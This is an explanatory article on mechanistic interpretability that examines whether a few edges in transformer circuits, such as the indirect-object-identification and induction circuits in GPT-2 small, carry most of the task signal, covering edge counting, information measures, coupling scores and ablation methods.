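# Information bottlenecks and high-bandwidth edges in transformer circuits: whether a few connections carry most of the task signal

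## Transformers as graphs of connections

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, step by step, what the network computes in between. They often draw it as a graph, with a dot for each computing unit and a line wherever one unit's output feeds into another. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of these lines, but a single task, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, may need only a few. Several research groups have reported such results, but how much the results depend on the model and how much on the way researchers drew and measured the graph is still an open question.

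### The residual stream and its edges

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is still commonly studied in this work, the vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP block takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

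Because the layers only ever add to the stream, one can undo the sum. Call any part of the model that reads from and writes to the residual stream a node, or component; here that means an attention head or an MLP block, plus the input embedding, which only writes, and the final output, which only reads. If $z_u$ is what node $u$ writes, then the input to a later node $v$ is

$$x_v = z_{\text{input}} + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u .$$

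The edge, or connection, from $u$ to $v$ is the term $z_u$ in the input to $v$. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this definition, as does most work on the subject.

The program that runs the model adds everything up and gives each node the total. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers draw edges between distant layers because the stream is additive, even though the running code never computes those edges one by one. A head near the bottom of the model therefore has a direct edge to a head near the top, regardless of the layers between them. However, the model rescales the vector before a node reads the stream (layer normalisation), and the scale depends on the whole sum, so the size at which each term arrives depends on all the others, even though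 the terms add up exactly.

An attention head reads the stream in three separate ways. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value, each with its own weight matrix. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which positions to read from, which depends on the query and key, is completely separate from determining what information to move, which depends on the value. An earlier node can therefore affect a head's attention without contributing to what the head copies, or the reverse. For this reason, the usual graph has three edges from each earlier node to each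 later head, one each for the query, key and value.

### How many edges there are

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Each layer therefore adds 13 nodes that write to the residual stream, and the input embedding adds one more.

A head in layer $\ell$ (numbering from 1) can receive the embedding and the outputs of all lower layers, which makes $1 + 13(\ell - 1)$ terms. It receives nothing from the other heads in its layer, because they run in parallel. Summing these terms over the twelve layers gives $12 + 13 \times 66 = 870$. Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, so the number of edges into heads is $36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$.

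The MLP block in layer $\ell$ runs after that layer's twelve heads, so it receives their outputs as well, for $13\ell$ terms in all. Over the twelve layers, this sums to $13 \times 78 = 1{,}014$ edges. The output adds another 157, one from each of the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks and the embedding. Together with the edges into the attention heads, the total is 32,491, which Hanna and colleagues also give and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) derives by grouping the same terms differently.

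Larger models have far more edges, since the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about eight times as many nodes as GPT-2 small. By the same counting method, it has 2,235,025 edges, 69 times as many as GPT-2 small. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,872,820 edges for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama.

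These totals depend heavily on how finely the graph is divided. Conmy and colleagues include this among the choices a researcher has to make: nodes can be whole heads, separate query, key and value nodes, single neurons, or separate copies of every node for each token position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) allows GPT-2 small 10,296 possible edges, which matches one edge, instead of three, from each head and MLP block to each head in a later layer, with no edges into the MLP blocks or the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) has 2,041 edges in its complete head-level graph, which equals 870 + 1,014 + 157, as would be expected if all the heads in a layer shared a single input. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each token position its own nodes and reports an average of about 593,000 edges for one version of a task on the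 same model.

Any claim that "x percent of the edges" carry most of the task signal depends on how the graph is drawn. A hundred edges are 4.9% of a graph with 2,041 edges, 0.3% of one with 32,491 and less than 0.02% of one with 593,000. Redrawing the graph would also change the number of important edges, since a coarse edge stands for several fine ones, but there is no reason to expect that number to change in proportion to the total.

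The graph also has an edge wherever the architecture allows one, so two nodes can share an edge without interacting, for example if the later one is insensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) separates the channels that a model's weights permit from the traffic that flows on particular inputs. The total of 32,491 edges is looser than either of these because it counts every place where there could be a channel.

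### A running example: who gets the drink

A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of a model's nodes and edges, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the most studied circuits, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The rule is simple in principle: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

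Wang and colleagues score the model by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Since a difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". But the logit difference doesn't show how likely either name is, and the right name gets a probability of only 49% on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so that figure and the 99.3% must measure different things.

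Most experiments on the task compare a clean prompt, which calls for the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which is minimally changed so that it calls for a different answer or no particular answer. Researchers commonly corrupt IOI prompts in one of two ways. Wang and colleagues replace the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name is repeated and the sentence has no single plausible answer. Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John", for instance to "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable.

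The task signal is the information inside the model that changes its answer. It is defined only relative to a baseline, so the choice of baseline determines what is being measured. If "Mary" appears in both prompts, an edge that carries only the fact that Mary was mentioned earlier carries the same information in both, and comparing the prompts will show no effect from that edge. If all the names change, the comparison will show that the same edge matters.

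Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced what a head sends along one route with what it would send on a corrupted prompt, and looked at how far the logit difference fell. The chain they found is easier to follow forwards:

- At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record that this name has occurred before, and where.
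- At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up that record through their value inputs.
- Also at the end, three name-mover heads receive what the S-inhibition heads wrote, through their query inputs. It turns their attention away from "John" and onto "Mary", and they copy the name they attend to into the output.

In a side branch, two more heads at the second "John" do much the same job as the duplicate-token heads. They depend on still earlier heads through their key inputs, so the circuit as a whole uses all three types of input to a head (query, key and value).

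The chain mostly carries information about where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues took the output of the heads at the second "John" from other sentences and put it into the original run. When the other sentence had the first mention in a different place, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they interfered with the S-inhibition heads themselves. When it had a different name in the same place, the logit difference dropped less than 8% as much. Since the sentence has two candidate names, the location is close to a yes-or-no fact about whether the repeated name is the one that came first.

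The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which complicate the circuit. Negative name movers write against the right answer. Backup name movers contribute little unless the ordinary name movers are disabled, but then they take over, and removing all three ordinary name movers reduced the logit difference by just 5%. The diagram also leaves out the MLP blocks. Removing any one of them after the first did little damage, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but it contains 18% of the heads (26 of 144).

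The account makes predictions that hold up. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of such sentences, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later searched from scratch for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on prompts with a repeated indirect object. It found all the components of the original circuit, with some added edges from the extra mentions.

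The task does not necessarily require the long chain, though. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a simplified version of IOI, with six-token sequences built from six names. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. One head raises the scores of both names and the other raises the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's, so their sum favors the correct name. This is a toy task, and every possible sequence was in the training data, but the result suggests that the number of connections a model uses for a task depends on how it learned the task as well as on the task itself.

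A second behaviour, induction, comes up almost as often as IOI. When token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, the model predicts B. For example, it continues "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". A previous-token head first records at each position which token came before it. An induction head then reads these records through its key input, matches them to the current A, attends to B, and copies it.

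### Bits, and what it would take to show anything

Logit difference is specific to one task and one pair of tokens. Information theory has more general measures, and we can define the three that matter here using the IOI sentence. Suppose half the sentences in a data set repeat the first-mentioned name and the other half repeat the second, and let $X$ denote whether a sentence repeats the first or the second.

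Entropy measures how uncertain $X$ is before one knows anything else:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

For an even split, it is one bit. If nine sentences in ten repeated the first name, it would be 0.47 bits, because guessing the first name would usually be right.

Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else, such as the vector $Z$ that some edge carries:

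$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

If $Z$ always identifies which name the sentence repeats, the edge carries one bit about $X$. If $Z$ indicates the right name nine times in ten, whichever name that is, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the edge carries 0.53 bits. If $Z$ has the same distribution for both names, the edge carries no information about $X$, no matter how large the vector is or how much other information it carries.

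Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Let $P$ be the intact model's prediction, 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John", and let $Q$ be its prediction after someone interferes with an edge, 0.5 for each name. The divergence is 0.53 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.74 bits, so the order matters. If the intact model had been certain of "Mary", the divergence would have been one bit. Many papers use natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69 nats, the value Bhaskar and colleagues give for a random choice between the two names.

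Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence to compare the full model with a candidate circuit. It works for any task because it covers the whole output distribution, not just two tokens. It also penalises changes that logit difference would reward. For example, directly disabling the negative name movers raises the score for "Mary" relative to "John", which improves the logit difference but increases the KL divergence because the output moves away from the full model's.

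Mutual information and KL divergence measure different things even when their values are equal. An edge can carry the full bit about $X$ even if no later node uses it. Later nodes may also use the bit, but cutting the edge (replacing its value with zero, an average or the value from another prompt) changes nothing because a second edge supplies the same bit, as can happen with the backup name movers.

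The bit that records whether John was named first or second could travel from the second "John" to the end of the sentence through the few edges in the diagram, or through hundreds of edges that each carry a little of it. A short list of edges with large scores can't show which, since the remaining thirty thousand could add up to more. It would be better evidence for the few edges if the model still gave its answer when only they kept their clean values and all the others carried corrupted ones, and lost the answer when only they were cut. Researchers call the share of behaviour that survives the first test the circuit's faithfulness. An equally small set of random edges should neither preserve the answer when kept nor remove it when cut. Even then, the result would apply to one way of counting edges and one corrupted prompt, and might not hold if either changed.

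## How wide a connection is and how much of its width is used

An edge could carry most of a task signal because it has more room than other edges, because the nodes at its two ends are well matched, or because the model happens to send something important along it. People could reasonably call any of these high bandwidth, so it helps to keep four quantities apart:

- Capacity is the most an edge could carry, given how many dimensions it has and how precisely the model stores each number.
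- Coupling is how well the directions in which one node writes line up with the directions in which another node reads. It depends on the weights alone.
- Information carried is the mutual information between the vector on the edge and some fact, such as which name a sentence repeats. It depends on the weights and also on the data set.
- Causal strength is how much the model's output distribution changes when someone cuts the edge.

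Elhage and colleagues use "bandwidth" for the residual stream as a whole, which has far fewer dimensions than the nodes that write to it have combined. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons share 768 dimensions. Wang's communication map scores every possible connection in a model, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies the signals that pass between attention heads, but neither work defines a "high-bandwidth edge". A claim about high-bandwidth edges is incomplete unless the writer specifies which quantity "bandwidth" refers to.

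Any two of these four quantities can differ. Suppose an edge from an S-inhibition head carries the one bit that identifies which name an IOI sentence repeats. The edge's capacity is about a thousand times larger. If every sentence in the data set repeated the first-mentioned name, the edge would carry no information about which name is repeated, because the answer would never vary. Its coupling would stay the same, since the weights are unchanged.

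An edge can also carry information without having causal strength, as with the backup name movers. Conversely, a head that writes the same vector on every prompt carries no information, but setting its output to zero can still hurt performance because, as Wang points out, later nodes depend on that constant.

### The most a connection could carry

In GPT-2 small, an attention head averages value vectors that are 64 numbers long, so its output can vary along at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, whatever the head attends to. A later head's queries, keys and values are also 64 numbers long, so each can read at most 64 dimensions. An MLP block can write to all 768 dimensions because it has 3,072 neurons, each of which writes along a single direction.

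An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers at each token position, so if the model stores each number in 16 bits, the head can send at most 64 × 16 = 1,024 bits per position. This limit is the same for all 28,512 head-to-head edges, regardless of how much cutting an edge changes the model's answer. Capacity therefore can't identify the edges that matter, but it can show that some tasks are impossible.

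Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, prove limits on what transformers can compute using communication complexity, the number of bits that two people must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. If Alice has the first half of a text and Bob has the second, they can solve any problem that a one-layer transformer can solve by running the transformer on their own halves and exchanging only what its heads would carry between them. The transformer therefore can't solve a problem that requires Alice and Bob to exchange more bits than its heads can carry.

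*Every Bit Counts* (2026) considers a single head whose values are single numbers with $p$ bits of precision. The task is to decide whether two strings of $k$ bits are identical. The head's output at the last token is a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. Alice computes her tokens' share of both sums and sends the two results to Bob, which takes $2p$ bits. Bob adds his own tokens' share to each sum and divides.

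However, Alice could hold any of $2^k$ strings. If she sent fewer than $k$ bits, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would give the same answer for both, although at most one matches his. So $2p$ must be at least $k$, and comparing two 100-bit strings takes at least 50 bits of precision.

The same count for a head with $m$-dimensional values gives $m + 1$ totals. A layer with $H$ heads can then carry at most

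$$H(m+1)p \text{ bits}$$

from one half of the text to a given position in the other. This is the sense in which such proofs bound a head's message by dimension times precision. For one layer of GPT-2 small, with 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the bound is 12,480 bits.

Sanford and colleagues let the MLP blocks compute anything, so that attention is the only constraint. In their first task, the model gets a sequence of $N$ whole numbers and has to decide for each one whether it and some other number in the sequence sum to zero modulo a fixed $M$. One attention head can do this without getting larger as $N$ grows. In the second task, the model has to find two other numbers that, added to the given one, sum to zero modulo $M$. A single layer can't do this unless the number of heads or their dimension grows as a power of $N$. They conjecture that deeper models have a similar limit, but their proof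 covers only one layer.

They also consider a task in which each position lists $q$ other positions and must compute the average of their contents. One head can do this only if its dimension is at least about $q$, ignoring a factor for precision. For comparison, they note that the largest GPT-3 model had heads of dimension 128 and a context of 2,048 tokens.

These results depend on the assumed precision. A single number with unlimited digits could encode a whole text, but unlimited precision is widely regarded as unrealistic, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). But with a fixed number of bits, a head can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough text. Theorists commonly let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the text's length, which would be about 11 bits for 2,048 tokens.

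*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) shows that some limits remain even when a transformer computes with unlimited precision. In one of its tasks, the first token gives a position and the answer depends on the token there. No one-layer transformer can do this on long inputs if both its dimension and its output MLP stay small. The proof bounds how much the MLP can extract from the vector it receives, rather than counting the bits in that vector.

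Deeper transformers have limits too. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a later result that, for any fixed number of layers $L$, a transformer's width must grow as a power of the text's length if it is to apply $L$ functions one after another. For an idealised class of transformers, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that Alice and Bob need to exchange only $C \log N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the model but not on the text. So these transformers can't copy every string or add arbitrarily long numbers.

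All of these are upper limits for long or difficult inputs. IOI involves only one bit, far below any of them, so if its signal is concentrated in a few edges, a shortage of capacity isn't the reason.

One model can also make better use of the same capacity than another. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) fix a total budget of $M = dL$ numbers, where $d$ is how many numbers the tokens can pool in each of $L$ layers. The model has to infer the hidden coefficients of a linear equation from examples. If the coefficients come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, spreading the budget over several layers is no better than using it all in one. If they come from a branching tree of possibilities, several layers do better, because what the model learns in one layer determines which information is useful to gather in the next.

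### How well two nodes line up

As the forum post *formalizing composition* observes, a model whose heads sent nothing to later heads would be equivalent to a single layer with all the heads side by side. Elhage and colleagues introduced a way to estimate from the weights how much two heads could send each other, the composition score. Wang extends it to other kinds of node and calls it the coupling coefficient:

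$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}.$$

Here $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier node writes to the residual stream, and $R$ is the matrix through which the later node reads from it. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier node writes only in directions that the later node doesn't read, $RW$ is zero and so is the score. Each pair of heads has three scores, because the later head's query, key and value inputs each have their own $R$.

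Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average,

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of the writer's strength in its direction $\ell$, $p_k$ is the share of the reader's sensitivity in its direction $k$, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two. If one side's directions are rotated at random, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small, with $d = 768$, that is 0.0013, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

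A high score $C$ does not mean that a connection is wide. Two heads that use the same 64 directions, all equally strongly, are as well matched as two 64-dimensional heads can be, but $C^2$ is only 1/64, so $C$ is 0.125. Two nodes that use only one direction, the same one, score 1, which is eight times as high, although their connection has 1/64 of the capacity.

In Wang's most extreme example, one node writes equally in all directions of the stream and another reads equally from all of them. Nothing is lost between them, but their score equals the chance level. Wang intends this, because the score is meant to pick out selectively aligned pairs. As a result, an edge that scores as strongly coupled is likely to be narrow.

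### Signals in one or two dimensions

Merullo and colleagues first computed the composition score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that the original IOI study had shown to interact. These pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction, and scored the components one at a time.

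The scores became much clearer. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from 0), one of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the 64 components scored five standard deviations above their average for coupling to the queries of name mover 9.9. The other S-inhibition heads also had one component that stood out. The duplicate-token head 3.0 had two components that were strongly coupled to the values of the S-inhibition heads. The edge from a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head had no such outlier. The signal there may be spread over more dimensions, or this method may be unable to isolate it.

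Merullo and colleagues tested whether these components matter by removing them from the weights. They scored how much more name mover 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John", from 1 (all attention on "Mary") to -1 (all on "John"). Removing the best-coupled component of a single S-inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7–14%, though in head 7.3 it made little difference.

A more demanding test kept one component in each S-inhibition head and removed the other 63. With only the best-coupled component left in each head, the score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so four of the 256 directions preserved a little under half of the effect. With only the component along which each head writes most strongly, the score fell to 0.04. The direction in which a head writes most strongly can therefore contribute almost nothing to a particular task.

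Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's whole output with a point along its best-coupled direction. Moving the point one way made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which was the right answer. This agrees with the IOI study's finding that the heads pass on a name's position more than the name itself.

Swapping the signal in these directions between two minimally different sentences also removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and made the model prefer the other name in 35% of cases. A direction that other researchers had optimised for this effect removed 111.5%, reversing the preference on average, and flipped 45.1% of cases.

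High coupling doesn't always mean that an edge matters for a given task, and coupling alone can't show which task, if any, the edge is for. Merullo and colleagues searched the weights for other components coupled to name mover 9.9, and the most strongly coupled one came from head 8.3. Removing that component changed the attention score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, head 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next, so the edge may be useful for something else.

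The narrow channel between the S-inhibition heads and the name mover also held much less than its capacity. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects to buy, then repeated the list in a different order with one object missing, and the model had to name the missing object. They varied the best-coupled components of three S-inhibition heads together and recorded which object the name mover attended to. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, but with 9 or 10 objects the regions became small and began to break up.

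Placing the model in the right region raised its accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. Three 16-bit numbers can hold 48 bits, but distinguishing ten objects requires only 3.3. The tighter limit seems to be how finely the name mover can separate the values it receives.

This evidence comes mostly from one small model and from pairs of heads that researchers already knew to interact. Merullo and colleagues also found a similar edge in Pythia-160m, a model of about the same size, where one component of an S-inhibition head carried most of the signal to a name mover head.

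### Scoring every pair

Wang scores all pairs of heads without first choosing a task. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each later head has separate query, key and value inputs, so these pairs give 28,512 edges. These are all the edges into heads except those from the embedding and the MLP blocks.

Few of these edges are at chance. Through the key input, 55% of pairs align more than two standard deviations above what random directions would give. Another 34% are more than two standard deviations below, which means the later head in those pairs is less sensitive than chance to what the earlier head writes. Through the value input, the figures are 25% and 65%. In a model with random weights, only about 2% of pairs fall on either side, so the pattern comes from training.

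Comparing edges with random directions would therefore select almost half of them. Wang instead compares each edge with others that use the same kind of input and span the same number of layers, and keeps the exceptional ones, allowing for about 5% false positives. That leaves 1,051 edges, or 3.7%. In the much larger Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, the share is 7.6%.

Wang estimates the typical spread of scores from medians, so the exceptional edges don't inflate it. Using the ordinary mean and standard deviation would have removed 61% of the selected edges. The method never runs the model on any text, so the 3.7% is only the share of pairs that are unusually well matched. These could be quite different from the pairs that carry the most signal.

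The map recovers some known structure. For every known induction head, the earlier head most strongly coupled to its keys is 4.11, which researchers had already identified as a previous-token head from the model's behaviour. The selected edges also divide the heads into five groups, one of which has 30 heads and includes all five known induction heads.

Wang tested this group on a copying task in which the model reads 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat of them. The model can predict the second block by copying the first, but it has no way to predict the first. The induction gain is the difference in average loss between the two blocks, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Wang then replaced the output of chosen heads with its average, which keeps any constant part but removes whatever depends on the prompt.

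| Heads frozen in GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% |
| Known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Group without the known induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The remaining heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% |
| Random heads, matched to the whole group (median) | 30 | 1.9% |

Head 4.11 has the strongest coupling to the keys of all five induction heads, but freezing it reduces the gain by only 1.9%. Freezing the other 24 heads reduces it by 13.5%, which isn't clearly more than chance, since freezing one random set of the same size reduced it by 36.1%. Freezing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%. Head 4.11 and the others apparently compensate for each other, so freezing one at a time is a poor measure of what each contributes.

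The 94.7% is good evidence that these 30 heads do most of the copying, but weaker evidence about edges, because freezing a head changes what it sends along all its edges, including those that Wang's method did not select. Showing that the 1,051 edges are the ones that matter would require cutting them individually and leaving the heads' other edges intact.

The result is also less striking in some other models. In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding group of 47 heads accounts for 93.4% of the gain, compared with 2.0% for random heads. In Pythia-2.8B, the group accounts for 97.1% but contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which is too many to call a few. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random heads outside the group removed 63.5% of the gain, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

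Coupling to neurons also has some predictive value, though the effect is spread across many neurons. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by their coupling to the five induction heads. Freezing the top 100 removed only 0.6% of the gain. Freezing the top 1,000, which are 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5%, while freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%.

### Deleting two directions from the whole stream

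The same scores can also show which directions of the residual stream the heads use most. Wang added up each direction's coupling to all the heads and to the matrices that take tokens in and produce the output, then took the ten leading directions and chose the two most associated with a token's position as compared with its identity, because induction depends on finding where something occurred before. Wang then deleted these two from the stream before every layer and before the output.

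Deleting these two directions removed 82–96% of the induction gain in six models. In Pythia-6.9B, they make up 0.05% of the residual stream, which is 4,096 numbers wide. The table lists this result, the increase in loss on ordinary text (in nats), and the effect of deleting the two directions along which the model's activity on ordinary text varies most.

| Model | Gain removed, Wang's directions | Rise in text loss | Gain removed, directions of most activity | Rise in text loss |
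|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

A rise of 8 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 3,000 times less probability, on a geometric average. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of 10.8 nats. The Pythia models have therefore lost nearly all their ability to predict text, which would explain why they also stopped copying. Their loss also rose by 2.8–4.0 nats on the first block of random tokens, where there is nothing to copy. Deleting two random directions made almost no difference to either measure, so Wang's directions are clearly important in these models. But deleting Wang's directions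 harms prediction in general in these models, so it can't show that the directions carry induction in particular.

The evidence is stronger in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, loss on the second block rose from 0.25 to 11.89 nats, while loss on the first rose only from 12.56 to 12.84. The side effect was still considerable, because loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats, which makes the correct token about five times less probable.

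These two directions also differ from the one or two dimensions that Merullo and colleagues found, which belong to particular pairs of heads. Deleting a direction from the stream affects every edge that uses it, so a behaviour could depend on two directions and still use hundreds of edges, all carrying part of the signal in the same plane.

The number of dimensions needed may also depend on how much information the signal has to convey. Wang cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who replaced parts of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B and found that a subspace of roughly 70 dimensions carried most of the causal effect of information about the task given in the prompt. That subspace is far wider than the channel for IOI, but it is under 2% of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

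### What actually passes along an edge

Capacity and coupling are the same for every prompt. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, estimate how strongly nodes interact on a given text. For an edge into a head's keys, they calculate how much the earlier node adds to the attention score at each position, then take the standard deviation over positions. They use the standard deviation because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the attention weights.

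To check this measure, they removed a node's contribution from the input to all later heads, or to all later MLP blocks, and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, ranking nodes by interaction score gave a similar order to ranking them by this damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

A large contribution on an IOI prompt may have nothing to do with the task. Chen and colleagues also traced the model's answer backwards and credited each node for its contribution. In GPT-2 small, nodes in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including control sentences in which no name is repeated. But the nodes from layers 2 to 6 that belong to the known circuit appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repetition. On a single prompt,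 an edge that carries the task signal can look the same as one that carries the same thing on every prompt, so telling them apart requires a second prompt.

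## Measuring what a connection contributes by cutting it

A second prompt also lets researchers test an edge directly. They run the model on one prompt, replace the signal from a single source to a single reader with the one the source would have sent on the other prompt, and measure how much the answer changes. This is the usual way to measure causal strength. The result depends on what replaces the original signal and on how the rest of the model responds to the change.

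### One edge, step by step

Take the edge from S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query input of name mover 9.9. The clean prompt is the IOI sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt has "Sally" instead of the second "John". The test goes as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the vector $z'_u$ that head 8.6 writes at the last position.
2. Run the clean prompt, save the vector $z_u$ that head 8.6 writes there, and record the logit difference.
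3. Run the clean prompt again, but compute the name mover's query from $x_v - z_u + z'_u$ instead of $x_v$. Leave its keys and values alone, along with everything else that reads from head 8.6.
4. Let the model recompute name mover 9.9 and all later nodes, and read the new logit difference.

For example, if the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.20, the edge's effect on this pair of prompts would be 0.36. Researchers then average this effect over many pairs.

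Replacing the head's output for every component that reads it would cut all its outgoing edges at once, a much less specific test than cutting one edge. Path patching tests a particular route. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, describes it as intervening on one path and leaving the rest of the network untouched. For example, to test only the route from head 8.6 through name mover 9.9 directly to the output, a researcher would also hold the nodes after 9.9 at their clean values.

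The same procedure works for any number of edges. Hanna and colleagues write the input to node $v$ as

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge they keep and 0 for one they cut. Here $z_u$ is whatever node $u$ writes during the current run. If an earlier cut has already changed the input to $u$, an edge that they keep can carry a vector that matches neither prompt. So the effect of two cuts needn't be the sum of their separate effects.

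### Zero, average or another prompt

Zero ablation replaces the source's vector with zeros to test what happens if the source writes nothing to this reader. The reader may never have received such an input in training. Hanna and colleagues cite a warning from Chan and colleagues (2022) that zeroing even an unimportant node can break a model.

Mean ablation replaces the signal on the connection with the source's average output over a data set. This keeps any constant part of the output, so it tests whether the variation between prompts matters. But the average may be a vector the source never writes. For example, if a head writes one vector when the first name is repeated and the opposite vector when the second name is repeated, its average over a balanced data set is zero.

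Resample ablation, or activation patching, replaces the source's output with its output on another prompt. If that prompt is chosen at random from the data set, the test picks up every difference between the two prompts, including topic and sentence length. A matched corrupted prompt isolates the difference the researcher chose. Hanna and colleagues believe that averages over corrupted prompts would give similar results to matched prompts.

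Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale. Their prompts are pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact they assert. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Replacing $a$ with a value $v$ then gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

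The clean value has dose 1, the partner's value has dose −1, and the midpoint, which doesn't favour either statement, has dose 0.

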